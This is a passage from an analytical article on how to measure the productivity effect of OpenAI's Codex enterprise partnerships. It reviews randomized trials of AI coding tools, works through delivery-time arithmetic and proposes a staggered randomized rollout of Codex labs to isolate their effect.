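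Cisco's claim about its security product has the same gap. Both companies may well have saved a great deal, but to show how much, they would need start and finish times for similar jobs done before Codex and a count of the faults found afterwards.

### Trials of AI coding tools

People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. The best-known evidence is a randomized trial published in July 2025 by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

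The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Today's agents finish tasks that the outdated models in that trial could not, so its slowdown shouldn't be applied to Codex in late 2026. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is more durable, because it comes from how people judge their own work. It's a reason to discount any customer result that relies on engineers' own estimates of what they saved.

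METR's follow-up shows that the question has become harder to study. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helps most. Timing was also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

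Earlier evidence from large companies was more favorable. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. The companies gave a random group access to GitHub Copilot, then mainly a code-completion tool. Programmers who used it finished about 26% more pull requests, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%, and less experienced programmers gained more. Accenture, one of OpenAI's Codex partners, has therefore already taken part in the kind of experiment that could measure Codex's effect on productivity.

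More pull requests doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, since people may just split their work into smaller pieces. The trial also measured output rather than time, so its 26% can't be compared directly with METR's 19%.

The clearest figures on review time come from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. In 2025 it analyzed records from more than 10,000 programmers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and there were 9% more bugs per programmer. Faros compared teams that had chosen to adopt AI with teams that hadn't, so other differences between them could explain part of this. This pattern is expected when writing code speeds up and reviewing it doesn't, as in the earlier example of the growing review queue.

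Few people have measured how well agents do in ordinary use. According to Johnston and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues collected real coding-agent sessions from open-source programmers in 2026 and found that users often had to correct the agent. Tests that give an agent one well-defined problem leave out the time users spend making those corrections.

### From a faster task to a faster release

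A hypothetical change to a bank's payment system takes 20 working days from request to release: 4 for approval, 5 for writing the code, 3 for review, 5 for testing and 3 waiting for the next release. If Codex halves the writing time, the total falls to 17.5 days, a reduction of 12.5%. Even if writing the code took no time, the customer would still wait 15 days. If the bank releases changes only on fixed dates, saving 2.5 days may not make the release any earlier.

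If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and Codex saves a share *s* of the time spent on that step, the total time falls by a share *p* × *s*. Here that is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

Johnston and colleagues cite 2026 work by Demirer and colleagues, who also conclude that large gains on single tasks only partly turn into more final output, because the human steps that follow slow the process. They also cite a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, who gave office workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that they did more tasks or different ones.

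In a second paper, Demirer and colleagues found that AI helps most when it can carry out several connected steps in a row. In the bank example, Codex might write and test the change, if somebody has given it a working test environment. Halving the 10 days those two steps take would save 5 days, twice as much as before. A team that has Codex write the code but sends it to another department for testing loses half of that saving.

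The best argument that Codex Labs and the consultancies could make a difference is that companies may have to reorganize their work to gain much from agents. OpenAI wants them to help companies connect an agent to a test system, write down how to build the program and decide who may approve a change. Johnston and colleagues compare this reorganization to the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else where it was. The large gains came only after they rearranged the factory around small motors, which took decades.

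However, this argument is about what good installation could do. An integrator that installs Codex but leaves approval meetings and release dates unchanged has only replaced a tool, without reorganizing the work around it.

### What the partnerships may have caused

The total number of users is almost useless for judging the partnerships. Codex was growing quickly before April. After April, OpenAI released stronger models, gave new enterprise users two free months, added Codex to Amazon's cloud service, lifted usage limits and merged two products. Any of these could have brought in more users than the seven consultancies did. The timing suggests only that the launch had no quick effect, because growth slowed in the weeks that followed.

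That slowdown isn't evidence that the partnerships failed either. Large companies take months to approve a supplier, so few projects that began in April would have had many users by June. Even very good results for the firms would also have little effect on the total. If each of the seven firms brought Codex to 20 clients with 1,000 programmers each, they would add 140,000 users, or 0.35% of 40 million.

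Use by business customers would be a better guide, and OpenAI reports that it is growing fast. But those customers include companies that started using Codex without any help. 虎嗅 noted in August that there was no public data on how many Codex users become high-paying business customers.

The closest thing to evidence about training comes from inside OpenAI. Codex's share of output in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues mention that this coincided with an internal push that included training sessions and regular feedback, which sounds a lot like a Codex Lab. However, OpenAI had also updated Codex on 16 April with features for work other than programming, so its lawyers had a new reason to use it that month whether or not anyone trained them. They also faced much stronger pressure to switch, as OpenAI employees,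 than a lawyer at an insurer would.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect

OpenAI could test whether the labs work by choosing at random which companies get one first, then comparing them with the companies still waiting. Some companies probably have to wait for a lab anyway.

1. OpenAI takes companies that have asked for a lab and already have access to Codex. It pairs companies of similar size, industry, age of software and current Codex use.
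2. Each company records its delivery times and the faults that reach its users for three months.
3. In each pair, a coin toss decides which company gets a lab in January and which gets one in July.
4. In June, before the second group starts, OpenAI compares how much each group has changed.

Both groups have the same models, prices and usage limits in those months, so any changes in these should affect both about equally. Suppose a typical software change initially takes 20 days from request to release in both groups. By June it takes 15 days in the companies that had a lab and 17 in those still waiting. The effect of the lab is (15 − 20) − (17 − 20) = −2 days. Someone writing a press release from the first group's figures alone would credit the lab with a 5-day reduction.

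The July labs offer a second check, because the other group should then improve by a similar amount. To learn about the consultancies, OpenAI would also need groups with a consultancy but no lab, and groups with both. A group that got the same consultancy with Claude Code would also be useful, since a good integrator may help as much with one agent as with another.

Such a trial would need many companies. If the change in delivery time varies between companies with a standard deviation of 5 days, detecting a 2-day difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of finding a real effect would take about 98 companies in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ 2²). Pairing companies well would reduce that number somewhat. OpenAI may not have run that many labs.

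One of the consultancies could run a smaller version alone. A firm with 200 teams working on clients' software could introduce Codex to 100 of them, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. Teams in one firm are more alike than companies are, which makes a small effect easier to see. But teams in one firm also talk to each other, and those still waiting for Codex may borrow project instructions from those already using it, which would make Codex look less useful than it is.

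Without a randomized trial, an analyst could still learn something by comparing companies that began in May with similar ones that began in November. Eager companies tend to start first and may already have been improving, so the comparison means little unless the two groups had similar trends before May. OpenAI knows the dates of its labs and how much each customer uses Codex, but the customers hold the release dates and fault records and would have to agree to share them.
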